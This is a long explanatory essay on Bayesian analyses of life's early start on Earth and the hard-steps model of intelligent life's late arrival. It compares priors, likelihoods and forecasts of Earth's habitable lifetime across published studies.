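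## Life's early start on Earth and how common life is

Cosmologists can take thousands of measurements inside their one universe, but biologists who want to know how easily life begins have a single date as their main evidence from Earth. Life existed within a few hundred million years of Earth becoming habitable, and many people, including Carl Sagan, have concluded that abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living matter, must be easy. Because of the observation selection effect, we can learn almost nothing from the mere presence of life on Earth. But life might have begun later, so its early start could be evidence. Since 2002 researchers have tried to calculate how strong that evidence is.

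### The biogenesis lottery

Lineweaver and Davis (2002), in *Does the Rapid Appearance of Life on Earth Suggest that Life is Common...?*, compared the early Earth to a gambler who buys one lottery ticket a day. A gambler who wins on the third day probably has a daily chance nearer to a third than to a hundredth. But Earth is like a gambler picked from a group whose members have all won, since planets without life have nobody on them to ask the question. Suppose everyone in the group won within 12 days, and the chosen gambler won within the first three. Picking from this group guaranteed a win but not an early one, so we can still learn something about the odds from the timing.

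A planet's "day" is the longest time life could have taken to appear on Earth. Impacts probably kept Earth lifeless for roughly its first 500 million years, and carbon isotopes in ancient rocks suggested that life had been present for about 4 billion of the planet's 4.57 billion years. That leaves around 100 million years for life to appear, and at most about 600 million.

Let q be the chance that life arises on an Earth-like planet within one period of 600 million years. If q is 30%, 93% of such planets have life by the time they are as old as Earth, and life arose in the first period on 32% of those inhabited planets. If q is 3%, 20% have life by then, and it arose in the first period on 14% of those. Life's early start on Earth therefore favours the higher value by a Bayes factor of 32/14, or about 2.3.

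Lineweaver and Davis concluded, with 95% confidence, that life arises on more than 13% of Earth-like planets older than about a billion years. They warned that this would not follow if life could only begin early, for example because it needed the heat and chemical disturbance of the early impacts. They also did not know how many planets have the same chance of life as Earth.

### Where the 13% came from

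A Bayes factor of 2.3 is small, and it seems odd that such weak evidence could support such a confident conclusion. To get the 13%, Lineweaver and Davis assumed that life could have taken up to two periods to appear instead of one. Among planets that have life by the end of the second period, the fraction that acquired it in the first is

q / (1 − (1 − q)²) = 1/(2 − q)

This fraction is 1/2 when q is close to zero and 1 when q is 1. The early start therefore cannot favour one value of q over another by more than a factor of 2.

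The confidence came from the prior, in which Lineweaver and Davis treated every value of q between 0 and 1 as equally probable. They described this as maximum ignorance, but the prior alone, without any evidence, implies a 95% chance that q is above 5%, and so that life arises within two periods on more than 9.75% of planets. Accounting for Earth's early start raised that lower bound only to 13%.

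Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, first traced the result to this prior. Under the uniform prior, q is as likely to lie between 0.49 and 0.51 as below 0.02, and has only a one-in-a-million chance of lying below one in a million. Someone who knew nothing about the chemistry would not dismiss such small values so readily. Brewer also expressed the prior in terms of the average waiting time for life. Its density falls off as one over the square of the waiting time, as does the prior implicit in Gott's rule, so the probability that the waiting time exceeds a given length falls about tenfold for each tenfold increase in that length.

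Brewer started instead from a prior that gives every factor of ten in the waiting time the same probability. The evidence then favours a waiting time of about 250 million years, roughly what Earth's history suggests. But the likelihood levels off well above zero for waiting times beyond a few billion years. When abiogenesis is that slow, the few observers who exist should expect life to have begun with equal probability at any point in their planet's past, and making it slower still does not change this. With Brewer's figures, the chance that it began in the first 250 million of 4.3 billion years is about 6%, so we would have to be, in Brewer's words, "moderately lucky, but not obscenely so".

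Brewer's own prior extends to infinite waiting times, so its total probability is infinite and it cannot produce a statement such as "more than 13% with 95% confidence". Such a statement would require an upper limit on the waiting time, and nobody knows enough about the origin of life to justify one.

### Time available divided by time taken

Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, set out the problem in the form most later work has used. They treat abiogenesis as a Poisson process, so the chance of life arising in any short interval is the same, whatever has happened before. The rate λ is the average number of origins per billion years. On a planet that has been habitable for a time t, the probability that life has arisen at least once is 1 − e^(−λt).

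The calculation also needs two lengths of time, both measured from when Earth became habitable. Call the time by which life had certainly appeared the time taken, a. Call the latest time at which life could have begun and still produced people by now the time available, b. We could exist only if life began within b, so the likelihood of finding that it began within a is

(1 − e^(−λa)) / (1 − e^(−λb))

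If λ is very large, life begins almost at once everywhere and the likelihood is 1. If λ is very small, the single origin is equally likely to have come at any moment in the time available, and the likelihood is a/b. The Bayes factor for a very high rate over a very low one is therefore about b/a, the time available divided by the time taken.

The philosopher Cowie (2025) uses an analogy in *Optimism in the Search for Extraterrestrial Life* to explain why b matters so much. A surveyor who wants to know how easy it is to win the lottery starts on Millionaire's Row, where only lottery winners can afford a house, and finds that everyone there has won. Similarly, if intelligence takes billions of years to evolve, the planets with observers will be ones where life started early, even if early starts are rare.

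In Spiegel and Turner's "optimistic" case, life took at most 200 million of the 3 billion years available to begin, which gives a Bayes factor of 15. This case assumes that evolution could have produced people in as little as 1 billion years. If evolution needs at least 3.1 billion years, life had only about 900 million years to begin. If that is so and the oldest convincing traces of life date from 800 million years after Earth became habitable, the factor is 1.1, which is practically no evidence. To get a factor of 300, Spiegel and Turner had to suppose that life appeared within 10 million years, and they stress that there is no direct evidence that it did.

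They then tried three priors on the optimistic case, each limited to rates between about one origin of life per trillion years and one per million years.

| Values treated as equally probable | Chance of less than one origin per billion years, before the evidence | The same chance after the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| All rates | 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| All average waiting times | 99.9% | Above 99% |
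| All orders of magnitude of the rate | 50% | About 12% |

Someone who starts with the first prior ends up certain that life arises quickly, while someone who starts with the second ends up certain that it doesn't, though both would sincerely say they had assumed nothing. The evidence changes the answer much only under the third prior, which Spiegel and Turner consider the most appropriate when even the order of magnitude is unknown. But the answer then depends on the lowest rate the prior allows. Lowering that limit from one origin per 200 stars to about one in the observable universe raises the 12% to nearly 40%.

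### Kipping's minimum odds

Spiegel and Turner had to assume how long evolution takes to produce intelligence, and that assumption alone can change the Bayes factor more than threefold. As Cowie points out, the assumption is itself an inference from a single case, because Earth is the only place where anyone has seen intelligence evolve. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, therefore treats the rate at which intelligence evolves as unknown too, and infers it together with the rate at which life begins.

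The wait for life and the subsequent wait for intelligence must together fit within T, the time for which Earth can support beings like us. Kipping takes T to be 5.304 billion years, the sum of the 4.404 billion years since the first oceans and the 0.9 billion years until the brightening Sun leaves plants with too little carbon dioxide. Let t be the time from the first oceans to the earliest trace of life.

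A graph can show each possible history as a point, with the wait for life on one axis and the wait for intelligence on the other. The two waits add up to less than T, so all the points lie in a triangle of area T²/2. If both processes are very slow, every point in the triangle is equally probable. Life began at an unknown moment before its first trace, which leaves each wait uncertain by t, so Earth's history lies in a small square with sides of length t. The chance of landing in that square is t² divided by T²/2, or 2t²/T².

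Now suppose that life begins very fast while intelligence remains slow. The wait for life is then almost zero, and the wait for intelligence is equally likely to be anything up to T. The chance that it falls in the right interval, which has length t, is t/T. Dividing this by 2t²/T² gives the odds for fast life over slow life:

T/(2t)

This simple form holds while the whole square fits inside the triangle, which on Kipping's figures requires t to be below about 0.9 billion years. Kipping shows that faster evolution of intelligence can only raise the odds, so T/(2t) is a minimum.

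| Earliest evidence of life | Age (billion years) | t (billion years) | Minimum odds for fast abiogenesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered microbial structures in Greenland | 3.7 | 0.7 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon isotopes in zircon crystals (disputed) | 4.1 | 0.304 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Estimated date of the last universal common ancestor | 4.2 | 0.204 | 13 to 1 |

Statisticians often call a Bayes factor above 10 strong evidence. The third row led to Kipping (2025), *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*. The result depends little on T. If the biosphere lasts another 1.8 billion years instead of 0.9 billion, the odds rise to about 15 to 1, and no value of T brings them below 11 to 1. Kipping adds that the result depends on the new date, and that life could still be rare if planets like the early Earth are rare.

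The odds of 13 to 1 are a Bayes factor, so they imply a 93% probability that life arises quickly only for someone who began with even odds. A biochemist who at first thought the chemistry made fast abiogenesis a million to one against would still think it about 77,000 to one against after updating. Cowie mentions published estimates that put the chance of assembling even simple life at random at one in ten to the power of several hundred. Those estimates assume that no chemical pathway improves on chance. One probably does, but nobody knows by how much.

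Kipping proposed an objective prior for the fraction of reruns of Earth's history in which life would appear. It favours fractions close to 0 and close to 1 equally. The odds in the table do not depend on this prior, but any final probability would. The prior is not neutral about extreme rarity, since it gives a probability of only about 0.06% to life appearing in fewer than one rerun in a million. Anyone who adopted it would have nearly ruled out most of the pessimistic views before considering how early life appeared.

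### The date of the last universal common ancestor

All known living cells descend from a single population, the last universal common ancestor (LUCA). *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* (Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues, 2024) estimates that LUCA lived 4.2 billion years ago, with a 95% range of 4.09 to 4.33 billion. The estimate comes from a molecular clock, a method that converts genetic differences between living species into time, using fossils and other dated evidence to set the clock's rate.

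LUCA is hard to date because it sits at the root of the tree, where errors from all the branches accumulate. Moody and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using five pairs of genes, each created by a duplication before LUCA. In the tree for each pair, every later split between species appears twice, once for each copy. Both appearances must have the same date, so each fossil can be used twice.

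The method still has to extrapolate a long way. Few rocks survive from Earth's first few hundred million years, and Moody and colleagues note that other researchers dispute many of the oldest fossils. The calibration allowed LUCA any age between 2.95 and 4.51 billion years. The minimum comes from chemical signs of oxygen-producing microbes, and the maximum from the impact that formed the Moon, which would have sterilised the planet. Some earlier studies had set a lower maximum because they held that life could not have survived a burst of impacts 3.7 to 3.9 billion years ago. Moody and colleagues dropped that limit because geologists now doubt how severe the burst was, and whether it happened at all.

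Kipping's conclusion is sensitive to the date because t is so short. At the recent end of the 95% range, 4.09 billion years ago, the minimum odds are about 8.4 to 1. Moody and colleagues also give a wider range, 3.94 to 4.52 billion years ago, that combines their different analyses. The odds are 5.7 to 1 at its recent end, and its early end is before the date at which Kipping assumes the oceans formed. Moody and colleagues infer that LUCA had about 2,600 proteins and lived among other microbes, so life must have begun before LUCA. If the date is right, this strengthens Kipping's case.

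The geologist Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution...*, compares molecular clock dates with geological evidence. Some clocks place the origin of oxygen-producing photosynthesis 3.5 to 3.2 billion years ago, while most of the geological evidence points to 3.2 to 2.8 billion. Dates from the two methods can therefore differ by hundreds of millions of years, and Kipping's "strong evidence" depends on a difference of about 60 million. This is a reason for caution about the date for LUCA, though it does not show that the date is wrong.

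### One likelihood that contains the others

In October 2026, Brewer returned to the problem with Lewis and Goodman in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. They wanted to know why different researchers had used different likelihoods for the same event. They used a rule called full indexical conditioning, a modification of the approach that Neal proposed in 2006.

Under Neal's rule, a reasoner called Alice takes into account that somebody with exactly her memories exists. If the universe contains M observers and each has a tiny chance ε of being exactly like Alice, the probability that such a person exists is about Mε, so Alice should favour theories with many observers. Brewer and colleagues find this unacceptable because Alice could become 99.9% sure, from her own existence alone, that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand, even if she had spent her whole life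 in a cell. They therefore multiply Mε by 1/M, the chance that Alice, out of all M observers, is the one doing the reasoning. The product is about ε for any universe with at least one observer, so the number of observers no longer matters.

When they apply this rule to a universe of N habitable planets, each with a window T for life to begin, the likelihood of a rate λ is the product of three factors:

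- 1 − e^(−NλT), the chance that life arises anywhere at all
- (1 − e^(−λn)) / (1 − e^(−λT)), the share of inhabited planets on which life begins before the planet reaches Earth's present age, n
- λe^(−λs) / (1 − e^(−λn)), the likelihood that life began at time s, given that it began before now

Brewer used the third factor in 2008. Multiplying the second factor by the third cancels the terms containing n and leaves a simplified version of Kipping's likelihood. Brewer and colleagues conclude that none of these likelihoods is incorrect. They differ in how much of our situation is treated as evidence and how much is left to the prior.

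The new first factor rules out rates so low that the universe would probably contain no life, and has almost no effect on higher rates. Suppose that life began on Earth after 500 million years and that T is 10 billion years. The best-fitting rate, two origins per billion years, is then about seven times as well supported as very low rates. The likelihood is almost flat below roughly one origin per 100 billion years, until the rate is so low that we would expect only about one inhabited planet in the whole universe. Brewer and colleagues use a million habitable planets as an illustration, and a larger number would extend the flat stretch to even lower rates.

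Kipping measured the height of the peak above this flat stretch, and Brewer and colleagues emphasise how long the stretch is, so the two results are compatible. A factor of 7 or 13 is useful evidence to somebody undecided between two hypotheses. It is much less useful when the pessimistic possibilities cover twenty or more orders of magnitude and the evidence cannot distinguish between any of them.

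Two steps in the new paper need more support. Brewer and colleagues argue informally that the choice of reference class does not affect the answer as long as the class is large enough, and they leave a formal treatment for later. They also assume that the number of observers on a planet does not depend on when life began there, which they concede may be unrealistic. If planets with early life produce more observers, we should expect to see an early start anyway, so the date is even weaker evidence.

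### Whitmire's argument from old evidence

Everyone discussed so far agrees that life's mere presence on Earth is weak evidence of how often it arises. Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, disagrees. The usual view, which the physicist Brandon Carter set out in 1983, is that the likelihood of finding life on Earth is 1 whether abiogenesis is easy or hard. Whitmire objects that anything has a probability of 1 once it is known to have happened. When we ask whether a coin that landed heads three times is fair, we use the probability that result had before the tosses. Physicists likewise counted Mercury's peculiar orbit as evidence for Einstein's theory of gravity, although they had known about the orbit for decades.

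Whitmire therefore asks how probable life on Earth was before it began. The time abiogenesis takes depends on chemistry, whereas how long a planet stays habitable depends mainly on its star. These times are unrelated, so abiogenesis should typically take either much less time than the planet stays habitable or much more. Life was almost certain to appear on Earth if abiogenesis is that fast, but had less than a one in ten chance if it is that slow. Since life did appear, the Bayes factor for easy abiogenesis is more than 10, and with equal priors the probability that abiogenesis is easy is above 91%. The argument does not rely on life's early start, which Whitmire accepts could be a selection effect.

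Whitmire is right about old evidence, but Carter's likelihood is 1 for a different reason. Nobody would have been here to notice if Earth had stayed lifeless, whereas the person who tossed the coin could have seen it land tails.

Whitmire's closest analogy shows the difficulty more clearly. Suppose that couples who use contraception have a 1% chance of conceiving in a year, that other couples have an 85% chance, and that you consider your parents equally likely to have belonged to either group. Your existence then makes it about 99% probable that they did not use contraception. This inference is good because both kinds of couple exist and the second kind has 85 times as many children. But Whitmire holds that abiogenesis is either easy on all Earth-like planets or hard on all of them, so the proper comparison is between a world in which every couple conceives easily and one in which every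 couple struggles. Both worlds have people in them, and everyone in the second who reasoned as Whitmire does would be wrong.

The argument works if we add the self-indication assumption (SIA), which says we should favour the world with more people in it. Whitmire mentions SIA as possible further support and calls it controversial, but the main calculation already needs it or something very like it. SIA also leads to much stronger conclusions than a factor of 10. If hard abiogenesis means one inhabited planet in 10²⁰, the same reasoning gives a Bayes factor of 10²⁰ against it, which no discovery about the chemistry of early life could plausibly reverse. People who accept SIA will accept this too, but the argument gives everyone else no new reason to change their mind.

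Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, draw a more modest conclusion from Whitmire's premise. If a theory predicts an average of n technological civilisations in the observable universe, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−n). They reject theories in which n is below 0.051, because that chance is then below 5%. Carter's defenders can accept a similar limit, because this one resembles the first factor in the likelihood of Brewer and colleagues. The limit applies to the universe as a whole, so Earth could still be its only inhabited planet.

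### What a second origin would add

All these calculations have the same weakness, which is that somebody will observe one origin of life, their own, however small λ is. A second, independent origin, such as one on a neighboring planet, would be stronger evidence that life is common, because we could exist without it.

Spiegel and Turner worked out the effect of learning that life had also arisen on Mars within a period of 500 million years. The likelihood gains an extra factor, 1 − e^(−0.5λ), which has no correction for selection. When λ is very small, this factor is about half of λ, so it shrinks towards zero instead of levelling off. In the optimistic case, Earth's early start favours a high rate over a rate of one origin per thousand billion years by a factor of 15. Life on Mars would contribute a further factor of 2,000, for a total of about 30,000. For a rate a million times lower,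 the total would be about 30 billion. A second origin could therefore outweigh almost any pessimistic prior. No improvement in the date of the first could do this, because even an instant start on Earth would count against slow abiogenesis only to the extent that such a start is unlikely to happen by luck.

A second case would also reduce the worry that Earth is unusual. If λ varies from planet to planet, observers are more likely to find themselves where it is high, as Spiegel and Turner point out, so Earth's rate may be well above average.

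The second origin must be independent. Meteorites could have carried microbes between Mars and Earth, in which case life on both planets might count as only one origin. A separate form of life on Earth would avoid this problem, but biologists have found none. Cowie argues that abiogenesis could be easy and still not have happened here again in 4 billion years, because existing organisms may already occupy every place where a new form of life could establish itself.

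For these reasons Chen and Kipping (2018), in *On the Rate of Abiogenesis from a Bayesian Informatics Perspective*, concentrate on planets around other stars. They compare three kinds of research: looking for older traces of life on Earth, using laboratory experiments to limit how fast life can arise, and surveying Earth-like planets for signs of life. Only the survey could set an upper limit on λ as well as a lower one, because it might find no life. If astronomers were sure that none of 100 planets that had been like Earth for 5 billion years had life, they could conclude with 95% confidence that λ is below about 0.006 per billion years. Chen and Kipping left out a fourth possibility, that chemists might create life from scratch in the laboratory, because a repeatable success would make their other calculations unnecessary.

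Real searches are unlikely to give such clear answers. When Spiegel and Turner wrote, one team had reported about 20 parts per billion of methane on Mars, a possible sign of microbes, while another analysis of the same data found no more than about 3. Astronomers are now using the James Webb Space Telescope to study the atmospheres of distant planets, but they too will have to rule out ordinary chemistry as the source of any gas they find. In October 2026 Brewer and colleagues still described Earth as the only planet confirmed to have life.

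## Humanity's late arrival and the hard-steps model

Life appeared early in Earth's history, long before humans did. Earth is about 4.6 billion years old, and humans arrived nearly halfway through the roughly 10 billion years that the Sun will spend steadily burning hydrogen. In 1983 Brandon Carter argued from this timing that observers like us must be extremely rare. Carter's critics mostly accept the dates but disagree about what determined them.

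### Carter's three options

The Sun's lifetime depends on how much hydrogen it contains and how fast the hydrogen burns. How long evolution takes to produce intelligent observers depends on biology. Carter saw no reason why these two times should be similar, yet they agree to within a factor of about two. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) sets out the three possibilities Carter considered for the average time intelligence would take to evolve on a planet like Earth if nothing cut the process short.

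The average time observers take to evolve could be much shorter than the Sun's lifetime. We should then find ourselves on a much younger Earth, and Carter found it "hard to think of any particular reason" for a long delay. The average could also be close to the time we took, but Carter thought this much less plausible in advance because it would require a coincidence between stars and biology. The remaining possibility was that the average is far longer than the Sun's lifetime. Most planets would then never produce observers. On the few that did, observers would have to appear before their star burned out, and would probably take a time comparable to its lifetime, as we did. On this view, the similarity between the time we took and the Sun's lifetime is an observation selection effect.

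A rough calculation shows how strong each rejection is. It treats the appearance of observers as a single random event and counts only planets where this happens within 10 billion years. An arrival at 5 billion years is then about 1,100 times as likely with an extremely long average wait as with an average of 500 million years, but only about 1.2 times as likely as with an average of 5 billion years. The evidence therefore counts heavily against a short average, provided nothing delayed evolution. The case against an average near 5 billion years depends almost entirely on the prior. Carter's prior is reasonable if the average could be anything from millions of years to trillions of trillions, since very little of that range lies near 5 billion.

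### Steps against a deadline

Carter proposed that intelligence might take so long because it required one or more hard steps. A hard step is a change that must happen before intelligent observers can exist, and that has an expected waiting time longer than the time available. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, compares this to throwing a die. Two sixes in a row are easy to get in several hundred throws, but the chance of getting them in a dozen is only about 24%.

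Suppose a hard step happens at an average rate of λ per billion years. Over a time t much shorter than the average wait, the chance that it happens is about λt. If n hard steps must happen in a fixed order, the chance of completing them all within t is about

λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × tⁿ / n!

The n! (1 × 2 × … × n) allows for the order, since n random events fall in the required order only once in n! times. The chance therefore grows as t to the power n. Now consider only the planets that complete every step before their habitable window closes at time T. The fraction of them that had already finished by an earlier time t is

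(t/T)ⁿ

The rates cancel out. Half of the successful planets finish in the first half of the window if there is one hard step, but only one in 32 does if there are five.

The spacing of the steps does not depend on the rates either. On a successful planet, the hard steps fall like n random points on a line of length T. These points divide the line into n + 1 pieces with the same average length, so the average interval between steps and the average time left after the last step are both T/(n + 1).

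In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines someone who has an hour to finish four tasks, the first easy and the others hard. In the rare cases when the person finishes all four, the first takes about 0.1 hours on average. Each of the others takes about 0.23 hours, however hard it is, and about 0.23 hours remain at the end. People therefore can't infer how hard a step was from how long it took, if it was one of the hard ones, and this also applies when they use evolution's timetable to forecast AI.

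In 1998 Hanson proposed using this result to test the model. If the major changes in the history of life were hard steps, they should be about as far apart, on average, as we are from the end of Earth's habitability.

### How long Earth has left

The last of n hard steps comes, on average, at nT/(n + 1), and T/(n + 1) remains. Dividing the first by the second gives a simple estimate:

number of hard steps = time elapsed / time left

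Liquid water has existed on Earth for about 4.4 billion years. We can only forecast how much longer Earth will stay habitable. Carter originally assumed it would do so for as long as the Sun burned steadily, about another 5 billion years, which implies about one hard step.

Earth will probably become uninhabitable much sooner, because the Sun is slowly getting brighter. In a warmer climate, rocks weather faster and remove more carbon dioxide from the air. This limits the warming but may eventually starve plants. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) reviews the forecasts. In 1982 Lovelock and Whitfield expected the carbon dioxide to fall too low for most plants within 100 million years. Ten years later Caldeira and Kasting pointed out that plants such as maize can survive on much less, down to about 10 parts per million, and extended the forecast to 900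 million years.

Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, made two further changes. They lowered the limit for such plants to 2.9 parts per million, which by itself extended the 900 million years to 1.3 billion. They also used newer evidence that weathering responds only weakly to temperature. Plants then never run out of carbon dioxide and instead die of heat after about 1.8 billion years.

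| Forecast | What ends the window | Billions of years left | Implied hard steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelock and Whitfield | Most plants starve | 0.1 | 44 |
| Caldeira and Kasting | The hardiest plants starve | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| Haqq-Misra and Wolf, shortest estimate | The hardiest plants starve | 1.35 | 3.3 |
| Graham and colleagues, longest estimate | Plants overheat | 1.86 | 2.4 |
| Carter in 1983 | The Sun runs short of hydrogen | about 5 | 0.9 |

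The number of hard steps ranges from one to 44, although every row uses the same facts about life's past. The recent forecasts agree with each other better than the old ones. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (Zhu, Graham and Abbot, 2025) finds that weathering of the sea floor could shorten the longest forecasts by about 300 million years, but that plants probably still have more than a billion years. Climate models also disagree about when the oceans will boil away. Haqq-Misra and Wolf cite estimates from 1.1 to 2.19 billion years from now.

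Even a perfect forecast of the time left would not determine the number of hard steps well, because that time varies widely among planets where intelligent life evolves. With 0.9 billion years left, our date of arrival is about 2.4 times as likely with five hard steps as with one. With 1.86 billion years left, it is only about 1.5 times as likely with three as with one. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) reports that an earlier analysis by Waltham could not exclude as many as 12 steps. A small number of hard steps also does not imply that intelligent life is common, because, as Graham and colleagues point out, a single hard step can be arbitrarily improbable.

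### Which steps were hard?

Carter first suggested two candidates, the origin of the genetic code and the final development of the human brain. After the forecasts shortened the window, Carter's 2007 paper expanded the list to six: the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, eukaryotic cells (cells with a nucleus), sex, animals and human civilisation. Carter chose six partly because two of Earth's four geological eons lasted roughly twice as long as the other two, and he assigned two steps to each long eon and one to each short one. People who can choose both the number of steps and which events count will usually find a fairly good fit.

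Mills and colleagues examined the five candidate hard steps that other researchers have proposed most often: life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotic cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them range from 0.5–0.6 billion years to 1.1–1.4 billion years, depending on the dates used. Mills and colleagues accept that this spacing looks like a success for the hard-steps model.

The proposed hard steps in Earth's history may fit the model a little too well. The model predicts equal gaps only on average. If five hard steps fall at random in a window of 5.4 billion years, the shortest of the four gaps between them averages about 0.23 billion years and the longest about 1.9 billion. The proposed steps are more evenly spaced than this. One possible reason is that people who draw up such lists tend to choose one landmark from each long stretch of Earth's history.

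### Estimating the rates

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated how slow each of up to four chosen transitions (life, eukaryotic cells, sex and intelligence) was likely to be, rather than how many hard steps there were. Their model gives each transition a constant chance per year, starting as soon as the previous one is complete. They corrected for selection as Spiegel and Turner had, dividing the likelihood of the fossil dates by the probability that all the transitions would happen before Earth became uninhabitable. The corrected likelihood again levels off at very slow rates.

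In the main version with four transitions, Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and will remain so for another billion years. Life appeared 3.8 billion years ago, eukaryotic cells 1.8 billion, sex 1.2 billion, and intelligence roughly now. The prior gives equal probability to every order of magnitude of the average waiting time, from a few minutes to 10¹⁹ years.

| Chance that a planet like Earth completes all four transitions in time | Probability before the evidence | Probability after the evidence |
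|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | 18% | 0.03% |
| More than 1 in 10¹² | 39% | 1.4% |
| More than 1 in 10²⁴ | 71% | 11% |

The observable universe has roughly 10²⁴ stars. If intelligence elsewhere needs similar transitions, the last row therefore gives an 89% probability that we should expect no other civilisation there.

The fossil dates have a large effect on the first row, favouring a chance below 1 in 100 over a chance above it by a Bayes factor of about 700. But the lower rows depend heavily on the longest average wait that the prior allows. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that, with three transitions, they would have to reduce this maximum to about 40 billion years to get even a 10% probability that planets like Earth succeed more than one time in ten.

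They consider such a low limit unreasonable, because some transitions might have required a rare combination of many parts. A protein chain of 300 units, for example, can fold in more than 10²⁸⁵ ways, and a blind search would take far longer than the age of the universe. Real proteins fold in seconds because evolution has selected sequences that fold easily, but evolution could not have helped before life began. The example shows that enormous waiting times are possible, but not that any of the four transitions had one.

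Their conclusion reverses under the self-indication assumption (SIA), which they set aside because it favours any theory with enough observers, however bizarre.

### Waiting for oxygen

The factor of about 700 depends on the assumption that each transition could have happened as soon as the previous one was complete. Eukaryotic cells took 2 billion years to appear after life began. That wait makes a fast rate very unlikely if they were possible all along, but it is much weaker evidence against a fast rate if the environment ruled them out for most of that time.

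Mills and colleagues propose an alternative based on a possible cause of our late arrival that Carter did not think of, the slow rise of atmospheric oxygen. The atmosphere contained almost no oxygen until between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, and oxygen did not settle near its present level until about 400 million years ago. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59% of today's level, and an open fire needs about 88%. Earth has therefore been fit for humans for only about the last 9% of its history. Eukaryotic cells needed far less oxygen, but they probably still could not have appeared in the first half of that history.

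In this model, environmental windows opened one after another, and each innovation followed once conditions allowed it, so no step needs to have been improbable. A trait can look unique without having been improbable, so innovations that seem to have happened only once are not a decisive objection. The model also removes Carter's coincidence. If the window for humans opened 400 million years ago and will close in 1 to 1.9 billion years, we appeared fairly early in it, and dividing the time elapsed by the time left gives an estimate of less than half a hard step.

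Carter had considered the oxygen problem in 2007. He agreed that the estimate would have to change if an outside cause had determined when oxygen rose. But living things produced the oxygen, so the rise could itself have been a hard step or the result of one. In that case, the available time should be measured from when Earth first became habitable, and the original calculation stands.

The disagreement is therefore largely about whether oxygen was bound to rise. Mills and colleagues cite models in which it was certain to rise eventually once oxygen-producing photosynthesis existed. The first rise takes about 100,000 years in some models and hundreds of millions of years in others, where it may depend on slow changes in Earth's interior. They concede that oxygen might never rise on a planet with a different composition, and that nobody knows whether Earth's history was typical. If the rise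 was improbable, the hard steps would be geological instead of biological.

Oxygen explains some of the dates better than others. It cannot explain when life or photosynthesis began, because both came before there was much oxygen. Mills and colleagues suggest that the early oceans may have been too hot for photosynthesis. Some chemical evidence points to temperatures above 70 °C, close to the limit for the bacteria involved, but many climate models give 0 to 40 °C. For animals, researchers disagree about how much oxygen was needed and when it became available. Humans appeared about 400 million years after there was enough oxygen for them, so something else must account for that delay.

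Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version in which oxygen delayed the last two transitions. They assumed that one became possible 800 million years ago and the other, intelligence, only when vertebrates reached land 340 million years ago. They still found a probability of more than 60% for rates at which intelligence appears on fewer than one planet in 10¹², and concluded that oxygen does not overturn their result. But their prior for two transitions gave such rates a probability of about a third, so the evidence contributed a Bayes factor of only about 3, and the case for extreme rarity after allowing for late oxygen comes mostly from the prior.

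Mills and colleagues claim to have a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, and the oxygen record is good enough to support that claim. They do not claim that they have refuted the model or that the evolution of *Homo sapiens* was inevitable.

### Replies to the new model

Hanson responded in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, and added to the post in February 2025 when the final version of the paper appeared. He accepts that any one of the great changes might have waited for the right conditions, but argues that it would then be a remarkable coincidence for the gaps between them to be similar to one another and to the time Earth has left. This objection was stronger when Earth appeared to have 0.9 billion years left. At 1.86 billion, the time left is more than twice the average gap between the five popular candidates, and those gaps are already more regular than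 we would expect from hard steps.

Hanson's other objection is that we see no sign of anyone else. Hanson had earlier argued that there must be a "Great Filter", one or more steps between dead matter and a civilisation that visibly spreads through space that almost no planet gets past. We have been very lucky if the filter is behind us, and will probably fail to spread too if it is ahead. Hanson estimates that such civilisations arise about once per million galaxies, and complains that Mills and colleagues do not say where the filter would be if every step up to humans was probable. Mills and colleagues reply that searches for extraterrestrial signals have covered very little of the sky. This is a fair answer about radio signals, but a weaker one about civilisations large enough to see from other galaxies. Hanson allows that expansion on that scale may be impossible, in which case the absence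 of visible civilisations is no evidence about our past.

In a more recent paper, *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) conjecture that there were only two hard steps, the genetic code and symbolic language. On their account, each required a code and a mechanism for interpreting it to appear together, because neither is much use without the other. In cells, for example, genes specify the machinery that reads genes.

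Two steps would suit the longer forecasts for Earth, but the first step seems early. With a window of about 6.3 billion years, the first of two hard steps should come, on average, about 2.1 billion years after the start. If life already had a genetic code 4.2 billion years ago, that step took at most 200 million years, and the chance of a first step that early is about 6%. The more conservative date of 3.7 billion years ago raises the chance to about 21%. Carter also started with the genetic code and the human brain as his two hard steps, and came to regard signs of early life as rather strong evidence against that pair.

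### Observations that could separate the models

The two models lead to different predictions about planets around other stars. If the origin of life was a hard step, astronomers should find signs of life on very few Earth-like planets. If only oxygen-producing photosynthesis was hard, many planets should have atmospheres like that of the early Earth, but hardly any should be rich in oxygen. Mills and colleagues expect both kinds of atmosphere to be common, with the oxygen-rich ones on older planets, and expect signs of technology to be common on planets that are old enough. If a survey found plenty of oxygen but no technology, a later step might still have been hard.

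Geologists can test the models on Earth by working out when conditions first allowed each innovation. If innovations consistently followed soon afterwards, that would support the environmental model. Long and irregular delays would suggest that the innovations also depended on luck.

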